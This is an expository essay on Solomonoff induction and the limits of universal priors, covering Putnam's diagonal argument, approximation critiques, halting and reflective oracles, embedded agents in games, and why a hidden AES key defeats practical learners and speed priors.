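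But a predictor can do much better if it does not have to be confident. It can number all the programs and, after $n$ bits of data, search the first $\log_2 n$ or so for one that reproduces the data and also gives a next bit, which it then predicts. A program that leads to a mistake no longer fits the data, so the predictor never uses it again and makes at most about 20 wrong predictions in the first million bits. Sometimes the search never ends and the predictor gives no answer, but on a computable sequence this happens only finitely often.

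Belot shows how to turn any such method into a computable prior. The probability of a 0 starts at 1/2. If the search ends after $k$ steps, the prior moves the probability up or down by $10^{-(k+1)}$, depending on the answer. One can calculate this probability to any accuracy, because a search that is still running can affect only later decimal places. The resulting agent leans toward the correct bit almost every time on every computable sequence. This is consistent with Putnam's result, because his condition requires the mistakes to stop, and this agent may go on making them forever, though ever more rarely. The lean is also tiny. After a search of 1,000 steps, it is $10^{-1001}$, so the agent would turn down a bet on the correct bit if the odds were even slightly unfavorable.

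Belot also proves that for some classes of computable patterns, a computable prior can learn even in this hesitant way only if it gives some probability to uncomputable sequences. An agent with such a prior cannot use the fact that its data are computable, even if it knows this. The universal prior was supposed to contain every computable hypothesis and learn whichever is true. A usable prior can do part of this, but only by giving up confidence.

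### Admitting programs that never answer

An agent can't simply list the computable hypotheses and average over them, because although a program can list all programs, it can't pick out the ones that always answer. If it could, we could define a function that, given the number $n$, runs the $n$th program on the list with input $n$ and adds 1 to the result. This function always answers, so its program should be on the list. But it can't be, because the function differs from the $n$th program on input $n$, for every $n$.

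Solomonoff and Levin avoid this problem by keeping all the programs, including those that stop giving answers. The new function then causes no contradiction, because if the $n$th program gives no answer to $n$, the function gives none either, and the two need not differ. This is why their prior uses semi-computable hypotheses, which mathematicians call semi-measures because their probabilities may add up to less than 1. The prior's probability for a string can be approximated as it was for the word "stories" earlier, by adding up the weights of the programs that have produced it so far. This total only rises, so the mixture is semi-computable and belongs to the class of hypotheses it mixes. Putnam's argument shows that a mixture of all the computable hypotheses cannot itself be computable.

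To find the probability that the next bit is 1, the agent divides the probability of the data followed by a 1 by the probability of the data. Its estimates of both probabilities rise as more programs finish, but their ratio can rise or fall. Suppose that after an hour, the total for the data is 0.010 and the total for the data followed by a 1 is 0.008, so the estimated probability of a 1 is 0.8. After two hours the totals are 0.020 and 0.009, and the estimate falls to 0.45. After three they are 0.030 and 0.018, and it rises to 0.6. The estimates eventually settle, but the agent can never tell that they have.

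Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, proved that no procedure can approximate these predictions from below. Sterkenburg has a simpler proof that reuses Putnam's trick. If such a procedure existed, its rising estimates would eventually pass 1/2 whenever the predictor's probability of a 1 was above 1/2. We could then write ones until the estimate for another 1 passed 1/2, write a 0, and repeat this forever. Each run of ones would end, because a sequence that continued with ones forever would be computable, and the predictor would come to expect another 1. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor wrongly expects a 1 before every 0. Since Solomonoff and Levin's predictor learns every computable sequence, the procedure cannot exist.

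Theorists distinguish several levels of computability:

| Level | What a program can provide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computable | The number, to any accuracy requested | Laplace's rule |
| Semi-computable | Estimates that only rise toward the number | Solomonoff and Levin's probability for a string |
| Limit-computable | Estimates that settle on the number, after going up or down | Solomonoff and Levin's prediction of the next bit |
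| Not limit-computable | No estimates that always settle on the number | On some universal machines, a mixture restricted to proper probability measures |

The last row comes from *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), which lists the computability levels of several versions of the prior. The mixture in that row has no missing probability, so it is a little surprising that it is further from being computable than the version that does.

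According to Sterkenburg, Putnam's argument still applies if we accept limit-computable predictors as legitimate and look for the best of them. For any limit-computable predictor, there is a limit-computable sequence built to defeat it, and the same happens at every higher level. An agent that has to act cannot wait for its estimates to settle, so it needs a rule for when to stop. If the rule is computable, the agent as a whole is a computable predictor and misses some computable pattern. If the rule is not computable, the agent is no easier to build than the ideal one.

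### What it means to approximate the ideal

The usual way to approximate a universal prior is to limit the search, for example to programs of up to 30 bits that run for at most a million steps. Raising the limits adds hypotheses and eventually includes every program that ever produces an output. An agent could even raise the limits with each new bit of data. But a program that keeps expanding its search is still a single program, so a sequence can still be built to defeat it.

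Sterkenburg doubts that it means much to call a method an "approximation" here. Any computable method approximates Solomonoff and Levin's predictor under some choice of universal machine and limits. For example, suppose a machine's code for Laplace's rule is the single bit 0, and its code for every other hypothesis is the ordinary code with a million ones in front. The machine is universal because it can still run everything. But an agent that considers only codes of up to a million bits on this machine will use only Laplace's rule. A rule that always assigns probability 0.9 to the next bit being 1 can qualify in the same way.

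An agent approximating a universal prior uses one method at a time, and the hypotheses that method omits have no influence on its predictions. This holds even if, as a defender can reply, the approximation is a series of methods that starts with Laplace's rule and includes each hypothesis at some stage. An agent that moves through the stages on a computable schedule also has its own missing pattern, as we have seen.

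Sterkenburg finds it very weak advice to tell people who design learning methods that they *should* try to approximate the ideal. The advice does not specify which of the infinitely many universal predictors to approximate, or which approximations work better in the short term. Every approximation also lacks the property that made the ideal attractive, learning every computable pattern. The advice is then only to include as many hypotheses as possible, and Sterkenburg asks, "did we need all this math for that?" Supporters would add that simpler hypotheses should get more weight, but every predictor favors whatever is short in some code, so this rules nothing out until someone specifies which codes are acceptable.

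Sterkenburg applies this to research on neural networks. In 2025 Mingard and colleagues reported that a network with randomly chosen parameters tends to compute functions that a common compression algorithm can describe briefly, and they noted a similarity to Solomonoff's theory. Sterkenburg is interested in the finding as a discovery about one particular bias. Explaining why the networks learn well would require asking which kinds of data that bias suits, and the universal prior doesn't help with that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* describes a tradition going back to Putnam that also doesn't look for a universal method.

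*I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory* suggests a more cautious kind of approximation. It treats a program that stops producing output as making no further prediction, rather than as predicting that the data will end. It adds that any approximation has a second gap, from programs that have not yet produced their next output. An agent could leave the weight of those programs unassigned. For example, if half of the remaining weight belongs to programs that predict a 1, a fifth to programs that predict a 0, and the rest to programs that are still running, the ideal probability of a 1 is between 0.5 and 0.8.

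This is a sensible way to represent what the agent has not examined, but the range can become uselessly wide. After a lot of data, the only finished programs that still fit may have had an initial weight of about $2^{-100}$, while the unfinished programs, which have not yet reproduced the data, may weigh $2^{-10}$ in total. The ideal probability could then be almost anything between 0 and 1. To predict anything, the agent has to bet that most of the unfinished programs don't matter.

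### Convergence or approximation

Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that supporters of the universal prior answer two familiar objections in ways that conflict. One objection is that the prior depends on an arbitrary choice of universal machine. Supporters reply that the choice eventually stops mattering, because any two universal priors dominate each other and their predictions therefore converge with probability 1 as data accumulate. The other objection is that nobody can compute the prior, and supporters reply that we can approximate it. Neth points out that computable approximations don't always converge, so supporters who rely on approximation can't appeal to convergence to answer the first objection.

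We can see this with two of the predictors above, Laplace's rule and the predictor that starts with a probability of 1/2 that the bits alternate. After 20 bits of the sequence 0101..., the second predictor gives the correct next bit a probability of more than 99.9999 percent, while Laplace's rule gives it 1/2. As the sequence continues, the second predictor's probability that the bits will alternate forever approaches 1, while under Laplace's rule it stays at 0. Both have the same data, and more of it will not make them agree. Neth cites a theorem by Nielsen and Stewart (2018) that if one prior gives positive probability to something that another prior gives none, the first must also give positive probability to the two ending up in maximal disagreement.

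One could require all acceptable approximations to agree about what has probability zero. They would then converge, but Neth notes that they would also all rule out some of the same computable patterns from the start. Ruling these out assumes more about the world than that it is computable, and the reason for having a universal prior was to avoid such assumptions.

Neth's dilemma also applies to the containment claim. If the claim is about the ideal prior, it describes an agent that nobody can build, and if it is about an approximation, it is false. Two agents with different approximations may be missing different hypotheses. Each could learn a pattern that the other never will, and neither would find out what it was missing by collecting more data.

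### A standard that nobody can meet

Solomonoff did not regard incomputability as a serious drawback. In 1997 he wrote that the probabilities defined by his theory could serve as "a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems". In a 2009 summary in *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, he said that incomputability "in no way inhibits its use for practical prediction". Solomonoff's *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI* even lists incomputability, along with completeness, among the features that make a very general problem solver possible.

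Sterkenburg compares this defense to ideal epistemology, the study of standards of rationality that no real thinker can fully meet. Such standards can still be useful. Nobody's beliefs are perfectly consistent, but a person who discovers that two of her beliefs contradict each other has a reason to revise one. Similarly, if she discovers that her predictor gives no weight to alternating bits, the universal prior gives her a reason to add that pattern.

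A good standard should also help us judge how far we fall short of it. Engineers cannot build a perfect heat engine, but they can calculate its efficiency from two temperatures and compare a real engine with it. When we compare a predictor with a universal prior, finding a better short program shows that the predictor falls short, but failing to find one shows little. The same is true of the theories that scientists miss. A universal prior also doesn't tell an agent with limited time which hypotheses to try next.

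Where the standard does give clear advice, an agent can often get the same advice without it. Giving half the weight to alternating bits and half to Laplace's rule adds at most 1 bit to the log loss of Laplace's rule alone, whatever the data. If the bits do alternate, it lowers that loss by about 1,004 bits over the first 1,000. This is a strong argument for adding the alternating hypothesis, and it follows from dominance in a mixture of two easily computed predictors.

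A supporter might instead say that she has the ideal prior and uses approximations only to work out what it implies. Neth accepts that this would avoid the dilemma, but doubts that a physical agent can have an uncomputable prior. We can reasonably say that someone who uses 3.14 for π has π itself in mind, because she could calculate more digits and would know how many were correct. But an agent that estimates a universal prediction may never know whether even the first digit of its estimate is correct. Little in the agent's behavior would then show that it has the ideal prior, though this doesn't prove that it can't have it.

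### Unaware of a pattern, or assuming it away

Putnam thought that scientists avoid the problem because they do not depend on a fixed stock of hypotheses. They can use the first proposed hypothesis that the data have not refuted. This method will settle on the true hypothesis if it is computable and somebody eventually proposes it. Sterkenburg replies that the comparison with Carnap is unfair because the scientists are getting outside help. No program could supply a stream of proposals that included every computable hypothesis, and a Bayesian with access to the same stream would do just as well. But if a predictor improves when somebody tells it about a new pattern, it is natural to say that it had been unaware of that pattern.

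Alternatively, one could say the predictor had assumed the pattern would not occur. The philosopher Colin Howson argued that a Bayesian's assumptions about the world consist in which hypotheses get a positive prior probability, and that any prior has to exclude some hypotheses. Carnap's reply to Putnam fits this description. Putnam had complained that Carnap's methods could never learn a law under which the objects in prime-numbered positions are red. Carnap answered that no physicist would seriously consider such a law. He had thought about the pattern and decided to exclude it, so he was aware of it.

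The betting test that Schipper describes also favors calling the gap an assumption, since an agent that follows Laplace's rule would bet everything against the bits alternating forever. The agent can also price bets on any finite stretch of the pattern, such as 0101, which it gives a probability of 1/30.

But these probabilities come from averaging over coins, and a program can calculate them without representing alternation. The program cannot take alternation into account however many bits it is given, so by Steele and Stefánsson's definition it is unaware of alternation. A programmer who notices the problem fixes it by what also looks like awareness growth. She adds the hypothesis and reconsiders the old data, as the food inspector did when she thought of contaminated test strips.

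An agent that knows its own program can describe the pattern it will never learn as "the sequence that always goes against my predictions", and it can understand exactly how that sequence works. It can recognize the pattern but gives it no weight, whereas the agent with the wrapped book could give weight to a possibility without being able to recognize it. Adding the pattern to its prior would change its predictions, and the description would then pick out a different sequence. Similarly, a person who has to guess which hand a mind reader will hide a coin in can't guess correctly, even though she knows he will always choose the hand she considers less likely. It would be odd to call her unaware of his strategy, or to say that she assumes he is doing something else.

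A probability of zero therefore doesn't alone show whether an agent is unaware of a possibility. Carnap excluded the law about prime numbers deliberately, but a program whose only hypotheses are coins, because nobody gave it any others, seems better described as unaware that bits can alternate. A defender of the containment claim could insist that this program has merely assumed that they don't alternate, and that every other gap in a usable prior is also an assumption. But that would imply that nobody is ever unaware of anything, since even a chess beginner who has never heard of *en passant* would merely be assuming that her pawn is safe from it.

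## A world with an uncomputable device, or one larger than the agent

The patterns that defeat a usable predictor are all computable, so the ideal universal prior contains them. But it leaves out other possibilities. Suppose an agent finds a box with a keyboard and a lamp. When someone types in a program, the lamp turns green if the program will finish and red if it will run forever. No one has ever found an error in the box's answers.

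Such a box could settle open problems such as Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. We can write a program that checks these numbers in order and stops at the first that is not the sum of two primes. It finishes if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, so the lamp would show whether the conjecture is true. Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether that program finishes. Theorists call an imaginary device that can do this a halting oracle.

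Suppose somebody types every program into the box in numerical order and records green as 1 and red as 0. No computable hypothesis can predict all of these answers with certainty, because it would then be a program that solves the halting problem. A computable hypothesis cannot give the whole sequence any positive probability either. If it did, it would have to give each correct answer a probability close to 1 from some point on. A program could then store the answers before that point in a table, guess the more probable answer from there on, and never be wrong, which would again solve the halting problem. So every hypothesis gives zero probability to the box being right forever, and the mixture does too.

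The ideal mixture would still predict the box's answers very well. If we know how many of the first million programs finish, we can run them all side by side until that many have stopped, and the rest never will. That number takes 20 bits to write down. If the instructions take another 500 bits, some hypothesis with a weight of about $2^{-520}$ gets the first million answers right, and the mixture loses at most about 520 bits on them. For the first billion answers, the limit is only about 10 bits higher. But each of these hypotheses covers only a finite number of answers, and none of them describes the box as a halting oracle.

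### What people can conceive of and the prior omits

A person who tested the box for years might come to suspect it was a halting oracle. Dai thinks an agent should be able to draw this conclusion. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* argues that enlarging the prior would only move the problem elsewhere.

Suppose we enlarge the prior to include whatever we can describe in second-order logic, a formal language for describing numbers and sets of numbers. This prior gives halting oracles positive weight. Now suppose an alien claims to have a device that can tell which statements of second-order logic are true. The logician Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that a language of this kind cannot define truth for its own statements. If it could, we could write a statement that amounts to "this statement is not true", which would be true if and only if it was not. The language therefore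 cannot describe the alien's device, and the enlarged prior gives the alien's claim a probability of zero. Dai thinks we would give it a small positive probability. A richer language could describe the device, but not one that does the same for the richer language's own statements, and Dai expects any formalization of induction to have a similar problem.

One commenter objected that the alien's device is inconceivable. If the device is part of the universe and can answer every question about it, we can ask whether it will answer "no" to this question, and either answer would be false. Dai replied that the device evaluates only statements of the logic, which are about something simpler than the universe containing the device. His reply seems right, and the halting oracle avoids the objection in the same way, since it answers questions about programs and not about itself.

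Dai's second argument uses Berry's paradox, about "the smallest number not nameable in under ten words", a nine-word phrase that names that number. Any prior over strings has a first string to which it gives less than some extremely small probability. That description takes only one sentence, so a prior that favors short descriptions should have given the string more. Commenters objected that the description doesn't count, because no program can use it to produce the string. Dai answered that physics might turn out to be uncomputable in a way that lets someone build a machine that outputs the string.

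These arguments challenge the containment claim's second premise, that whatever an agent could later conceive of is a computable hypothesis or a collection of them. A person can work out that two halting oracles would always agree, and can decide how much to pay for one. By Steele and Stefánsson's definition, this is enough for awareness, which answers a defender who might say that people know only the phrase "halting oracle" and don't really understand it.

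Another commenter suggested that if we ever found such a device, we should redefine "computable" to include whatever it outputs. We could then build a universal prior from programs that can consult the box, which would bring the box into the prior. But the box answers questions only about ordinary programs. A second box that told us which box-consulting programs finish would be outside the new prior for the same reason that the first was outside the old one.

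### Hypotheses as methods of reasoning

Defenders of the universal prior have a good reply. They can treat each hypothesis as a method of reasoning, a rule that takes the data so far and gives probabilities for what comes next, rather than as a possible world. The prior then needs to contain every method a reasoner could follow, which it can do even if the world is uncomputable. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) make this point in *Embedded Agency* about AIXI, the agent that plans with a universal prior. In their view, AIXI assumes that all algorithms are computable, not that the world is.

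Suppose a physicist believes that the box is a halting oracle and uses it to predict other things. When the lamp turns red for a program, she predicts that the computer running that program down the hall will never report that it has finished. Her method doesn't require her to solve the halting problem, because the box's answers are already in her data and she only has to trust them. If $b$ is her method and its shortest program is $K(b)$ bits long, the regret bound gives, for any data $x$,

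$$-\log_2\xi(x)\;\le\;-\log_2 b(x)+K(b).$$

The bound holds no matter what produced the data. A person's whole way of reasoning might take billions of bits to write down, which would make the bound useless until the data were far longer than that. But the instruction to trust the box is short, so an ideal agent would soon follow it.

The reply works even for a device whose answers nobody can predict. In the 1970s the mathematician Gregory Chaitin defined a number, Ω, as the probability that a program written by coin tosses eventually finishes. Its first thousand binary digits are enough to determine which programs of up to a thousand bits finish. No computable method of predicting the digits can ever do more than a fixed number of bits better than guessing. If two boxes both print the digits of Ω, the second a minute behind the first, the mixture will lose about one bit on each digit from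 the first box, but it will soon learn to predict the second box by copying the first. The physicist can do no better, even if she knows that the number is Ω.

The bound guarantees that the mixture will nearly match the physicist's predictions, but not that it contains her hypothesis. Suppose she says there is a 1 percent chance that the box is always right. The mixture gives this a probability of zero. No computable method can give that hypothesis a probability of 1 percent and also assign consistent probabilities to all the box's answers. The physicist cannot work out everything her belief implies, so her predictions do not fully express it, and the mixture matches only the predictions. If the lamp turns red for the Goldbach program, she concludes that the conjecture is true. The mixture predicts that nobody will ever find a counterexample, which is the closest a prediction about data can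 come to her conclusion.

Demski and Garrabrant list several other things that can go wrong when the truth is not among an agent's hypotheses. Its probabilities may be badly calibrated, its estimates of hidden quantities may be wrong, and its beliefs may swing back and forth forever. For example, suppose an agent considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads 70 percent of the time and that it lands heads 30 percent of the time, when in fact the coin is fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of the first hypothesis by 7/3, and each tail divides them by the same amount. After 10,000 tosses, heads may easily be ahead by 100, and the agent will then favor the first hypothesis by about $10^{37}$ to 1. Later tails will take the lead, and it will become just as confident of the second. If it started with even odds, it never loses more than 1 bit more than the better of its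 two hypotheses, so the regret bound holds throughout. (A universal prior contains the fair coin, so it would not make this particular mistake.)

The bound also covers only predictions. Demski and Garrabrant point out that all known proofs that AIXI *acts* well assume that its hypotheses include the true environment.

### An agent inside its world

Learning theorists call this assumption realizability. A prior satisfies it if it gives the true environment positive probability. The halting oracle would violate it, but we have no evidence that one exists. Demski and Garrabrant are more concerned with the ordinary situation of real agents, which are part of the world they reason about.

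Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, contrast two characters. Alexei plays a video game through a screen and buttons. He is outside the game, and his mind is large enough to hold every game he might be playing. Emmy is a robot who lives inside her world. She is smaller than it, so she cannot hold a detailed model of even one way the whole world might be. A complete model would have to include Emmy, and her model of herself would have to be as big as she is, however big her brain was. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! a Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, represent an agent as a machine simulated inside a universal computer, and prove that it is always constrained relative to its environment, whatever its capacity.

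AIXI resembles Alexei. It can handle every computable environment, but it is itself uncomputable, so its hypotheses don't include a world with AIXI in it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains that switching to Solomonoff and Levin's wider class doesn't solve this. An agent that plans with a mixture over that class is not semi-computable, so worlds that contain such an agent are outside the class too.

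An agent smaller than the world can still have the right hypothesis. Demski and Garrabrant note that Emmy might know the true laws of physics and how the universe began, both of which could have short descriptions, and still be unable to work out most of what follows. Her hypothesis would then be correct, but she could use it only very roughly. A standard Bayesian agent never has this difficulty, because the theory assumes it knows all the consequences of its beliefs.

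### Two players who model each other

Realizability is harder to satisfy when the world contains other agents who are also predicting. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If each player tries to predict the other by running the other's program, each simulation starts another and neither player ever moves.

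Demski and Garrabrant compare this to mapping an unfinished road whose builders will see the map and build the road somewhere else. A player's beliefs about her opponent affect how she plays, and a good opponent takes that into account, whereas an astronomer's theory of Mercury does not affect its orbit.

In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players in a repeated game learn to predict one another if each player's prior gives positive probability to what the others will actually do. Their play then approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could do better by changing strategy alone. Kalai and Lehrer called the condition on the priors a grain of truth. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best strategy for a player who is uncertain which of these strategies the others are using.

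*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes a small class with this property for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each strategy in the class cooperates until a chosen round or until another player defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. If you think your opponent will probably start defecting in round 10, your best plan may be to start in round 9, which is another strategy in the class.

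Making the class larger tends to destroy the property. If both players consider only strategies that take less than an hour to compute, finding the best response to all of them will usually take more than an hour, so each player's actual strategy is missing from the other's prior. If they consider every computable strategy, the best response is in general uncomputable, so the actual strategies are still missing from the priors. This resembles Putnam's diagonal argument, except that here the sequence that defeats the predictor comes from an opponent who is trying to win.

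### Reflective oracles

A reflective oracle, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced in 2015, is an imaginary device that answers questions about machines that can themselves consult it. Each question is whether a given machine, run on a given input, will output 1 with a probability greater than a given number $p$. The oracle answers yes if the probability is greater than $p$ and no if it is smaller. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random.

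The oracle's random answers prevent a contradiction. Suppose a machine asks whether it will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle always gave the same answer, that answer would be wrong. But if the oracle tosses a fair coin, the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, the one case where the oracle may answer at random.

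Wyeth and colleagues use such an oracle to solve the grain of truth problem. Their class contains every strategy that a machine with access to the oracle can compute. This includes all ordinary computable strategies and the best responses of players who are uncertain which strategy in the class they face. In repeated matching pennies, players who care mostly about the next round learn to choose heads and tails about equally often.

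Earlier theorems had suggested that no such class could exist. Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved one of them for games in which each payoff is changed by a tiny random amount. The players are then almost never exactly indifferent between heads and tails, so they have no reason to randomize, and they either fail to predict each other or fail to exploit their predictions. Wyeth and colleagues answer that their class is countable, so it cannot include arbitrary real-valued changes to the payoffs. The oracle can also influence the players' beliefs enough to make the two options exactly equal in value.

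Wyeth and colleagues also prove a result for players who don't know what game they are in and "are not initially aware of each others' existence". Each player uses Thompson sampling: it picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. The probability that each player is using a nearly best response approaches 1. These players are unaware of their opponents in the sense that nothing in their prior marks out part of the environment as another player. But the prior does give positive weight from the start to worlds that contain those opponents, as the containment claim requires.

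A reflective oracle is at best limit-computable, like Solomonoff and Levin's predictions of the next bit. A bigger difficulty is that all the players must consult the *same* oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for people in general, though they suggest it might roughly describe members of a common culture.

Meulemans and colleagues go further and put the agent inside its own hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a whole universe that produces both what the agent sees and what it does, so the agent has to predict its own actions too. Wyeth and Hutter analyze a version of AIXI that makes joint predictions of this kind. Besides reflective oracles, Meulemans and colleagues use a new oracle that answers questions about the predictions of a universal mixture of machines that can consult the oracle. With either oracle, the agents' hypotheses include a universe that contains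 such agents. With the new one, all the agents must have the same prior, and they can plan only approximately and over a finite number of steps.

These agents also reason differently about others like themselves. A universe with two copies of a 10,000-bit program takes only slightly more than 10,000 bits to describe, while one with two unrelated programs of that length takes about 20,000. A simplicity prior favors the first, so an agent that sees itself cooperate has some reason to expect its twin to cooperate too.

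An agent can have the truth among its hypotheses and still act badly. It may believe that any departure from its current behavior would be disastrous, and so never try anything that could prove it wrong. Meulemans and colleagues show that for any deterministic pattern of behavior, an agent can hold beliefs that make that pattern look best and never see evidence against them. They also expect any practical approximation of their agents to lose the grain of truth.

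These results enlarge the set of worlds a prior can contain, but the set still doesn't contain every world. Turing's argument also applies to machines with a reflective oracle, so a world with a box that determines which of those machines can finish would be outside the set. Dai's alien could claim to have such a box.

### Missing a hypothesis that the prior could contain

An updateless agent follows the policy that was best by its prior. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that this makes sense only if the agent's earlier self could foresee every possible situation. An agent inside its world must be able to think of new possibilities, so its earlier self does not know enough to make all the decisions.

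Unawareness and failure of realizability can each occur without the other, so enlarging the class of hypotheses need not remove unawareness. A matching-pennies player may know that her opponent is modeling her, and that none of her simple models of him can be exactly right. Her prior leaves out the truth, but she is aware, at least in outline, of what it leaves out. The physicist can likewise describe a halting oracle that no computable hypothesis captures.

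People are also unaware of many possibilities that involve no self-reference and would fit easily into a computable prior. The conservationist who released a moth to eat the prickly pear had not considered that it might also eat native plants. A simple ecological model could include this possibility, since the moth's diet did not depend on her predictions. Replacing her table of possibilities with a universal prior, or even one with a reflective oracle, would include the missing possibility in the mathematics, but she would still have to think to ask what else the moth eats.

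## A hidden 128-bit key: hypotheses that are short but too slow to find

An agent can ask the right question about its data and still have no way to find the answer. Suppose it receives a long stream of bits that looks like a record of fair coin flips. The sender is producing the stream with AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, which is the most widely used cipher for two parties who share a secret key. The smallest version of AES uses a 128-bit key to scramble a 128-bit block. The sender encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with one key and transmits the resulting blocks in order.

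The true hypothesis about this stream is short. A program needs only the code for AES, an instruction to count, and the key. If the code and the instruction take 3,000 bits on the agent's universal machine, the whole program takes 3,128, and its weight in the ideal universal prior is about $2^{-3128}$. The fair coin has a far shorter program, so we can ignore its length, but it gives each bit that arrives a probability of only 1/2. The program with the right key gives each of them a probability of 1. After $n$ bits, the odds in favor of that program are

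$$\frac{2^{-3128}\times 1}{2^{-n}}=2^{\,n-3128}.$$

The two hypotheses are equally probable after 3,128 bits. After 3,148 bits, which is less than 400 bytes, the right program is about a million times as probable as the coin hypothesis.

An ideal agent that already knows about AES needs even less data. Suppose it starts with even odds between a coin and AES with an unknown key. The first block gives it almost no evidence about which is true, because each possible block comes from one key on average. By the end of the second block, the chance that any wrong key still fits is about $2^{-128}$, and the odds favor AES by about $2^{128}$ to 1, so the agent predicts every bit from then on.

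### Trying the keys

A real agent can encrypt the number 1 with each possible key and compare the result with the first block. There are $2^{128}$ keys, or about $3.4\times10^{38}$. At $10^{18}$ trials a second, testing them all would take about $10^{13}$ years, nearly 800 times the age of the universe.

This assumes that no attack is much faster than trying every key, which experience supports but no one has proved. AES became a standard in 2001, and Green (2026), in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results*, writes that the deployed version has withstood every significant attack since then. Cryptographers usually attack weakened versions that scramble the block fewer times. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes an attack that an AI model found in 2026 on a version with 7 rounds of scrambling instead of 10. The attack takes $2^{89}$ operations and $2^{105}$ encryptions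 of blocks that the attacker chooses. Collecting those encryptions at $10^{18}$ a second would take over a million years, and our agent cannot choose what the sender encrypts. Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, thinks the model's failure to find a stronger attack may be more significant than the attack it found.

In November 2026, rumors spread that AI had secretly broken widely used encryption. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the result behind them concerned a different family of encryption methods and poses no immediate threat. *Black Box Cryptanalysis of AES128* (2026) reports that an attacker who already knows 48 bits of an AES key can recover the other 80, and it extrapolates from such cases to all 128. But brute force at $10^{18}$ trials a second could recover those 80 bits in about two weeks,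 so the claim against AES depends on the extrapolation. If AES were broken, the example would work just as well with any other cipher that resists every feasible attack.

An agent that tries $10^{18}$ keys a second for a century will have tried about one in 100 billion of the possible keys. Until it tries the right one, it predicts as if the true hypothesis were absent. The keys it has tried do not fit the data, and it has no reason to expect the untried keys to favor 0 over 1, so it gives each bit a probability of 1/2. After a million bits, it has lost a million bits, while the ideal agent has lost at most about 3,128.

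Yet the agent can write a program of a few lines that lists every possible key, including the right one. Two blocks almost certainly determine the key, so the agent needs the result of a calculation rather than more evidence. Alexei, the video-game player whom Demski and Garrabrant describe, would know the key after two blocks. Emmy, their robot who is smaller than her world, would have what they call logical uncertainty about it.

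### Methods that charge for running time

Since the search fails for lack of time, an obvious remedy is to account for time from the start. In 1973 Levin proposed a way to share computing time among all programs, now known as Levin search. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) describes a version that works in phases. Phase $i$ runs every program $p$ of up to $i$ bits for $2^{i-|p|}$ steps, where $|p|$ is the program's length in bits. Each new phase doubles the time for every program already running and admits programs one bit longer. The first $k$ phases take $2^{k+1}(k-1)+2$ steps in total.

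At $10^{18}$ steps a second, an agent completes 83 phases in a century. Even on a machine with AES built in, where the key alone would be a complete program, that program would not run at all before phase 128.

Levin search gives each program $p$ time in proportion to $2^{-|p|}$, without lowering the weight of any hypothesis. A long or slow program has no influence until the search has given it enough time. If the programs can read the data and there is a fast method for finding the key, the search will eventually find the key and take only a constant factor longer than that method. But the constant is about 2 to the power of the method's length in bits, so with a 1,000-bit method the search would take about $2^{1000}$ times as long as running the method directly.

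In 2002 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber used the same phases to define a prior, which he called the speed prior. Filan and colleagues study it alongside a variant of their own,

$$S_{Kt}(x)=\sum_{p\to x}\frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p,x)},$$

where the sum covers every program $p$ that prints $x$, and $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps it takes. Doubling the running time halves the weight, just as an extra bit of length does. Schmidhuber's version is the same up to a constant factor, except that it has $2^{-2|p|}$ in place of $2^{-|p|}$.

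A speed prior gives slow programs less weight than the ideal prior does. For example, instead of storing a key, a program could search for the first key that turns a block of zeros into a block beginning with 120 zeros. This rule probably takes fewer bits to write than the key, so the ideal prior gives the program more weight than one that stores the same key. But the program has to try about $2^{120}$ keys before it prints anything, so a speed prior divides its weight by at least $2^{120}$.

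The running-time penalty has little effect on the program that stores our sender's key. Suppose the program takes $2^{23}$ steps, about eight million, to print the first million bits. Its weight under $S_{Kt}$ is then $2^{-3151}$ instead of $2^{-3128}$. By the regret bound, a predictor that used $S_{Kt}$ would make at most 3,151 wrong guesses in those million bits.

Filan and colleagues prove general bounds of this kind. If a program can compute a sequence in polynomial time, meaning that $n$ bits take it no more than some fixed power of $n$ steps, then the number of errors that either speed prior makes grows only as fast as $\log n$. For random sources whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time, the extra expected loss of $S_{Kt}$ is at most

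$$2D_n+2\sqrt{L_nD_n},$$

where $L_n$ is the expected loss of a predictor that knows the source, and $D_n$ grows no faster than $\log n$. They leave open whether Schmidhuber's prior has a similar bound for random sources.

These bounds limit the number of errors but not the computation needed to make the predictions. In general, the known methods for approximating Schmidhuber's prior take time exponential in the length of the data, and those for $S_{Kt}$ take doubly exponential time. Neither prior is computable in polynomial time, because if it were, one could build a polynomial-time sequence to defeat it, as Putnam did for computable predictors.

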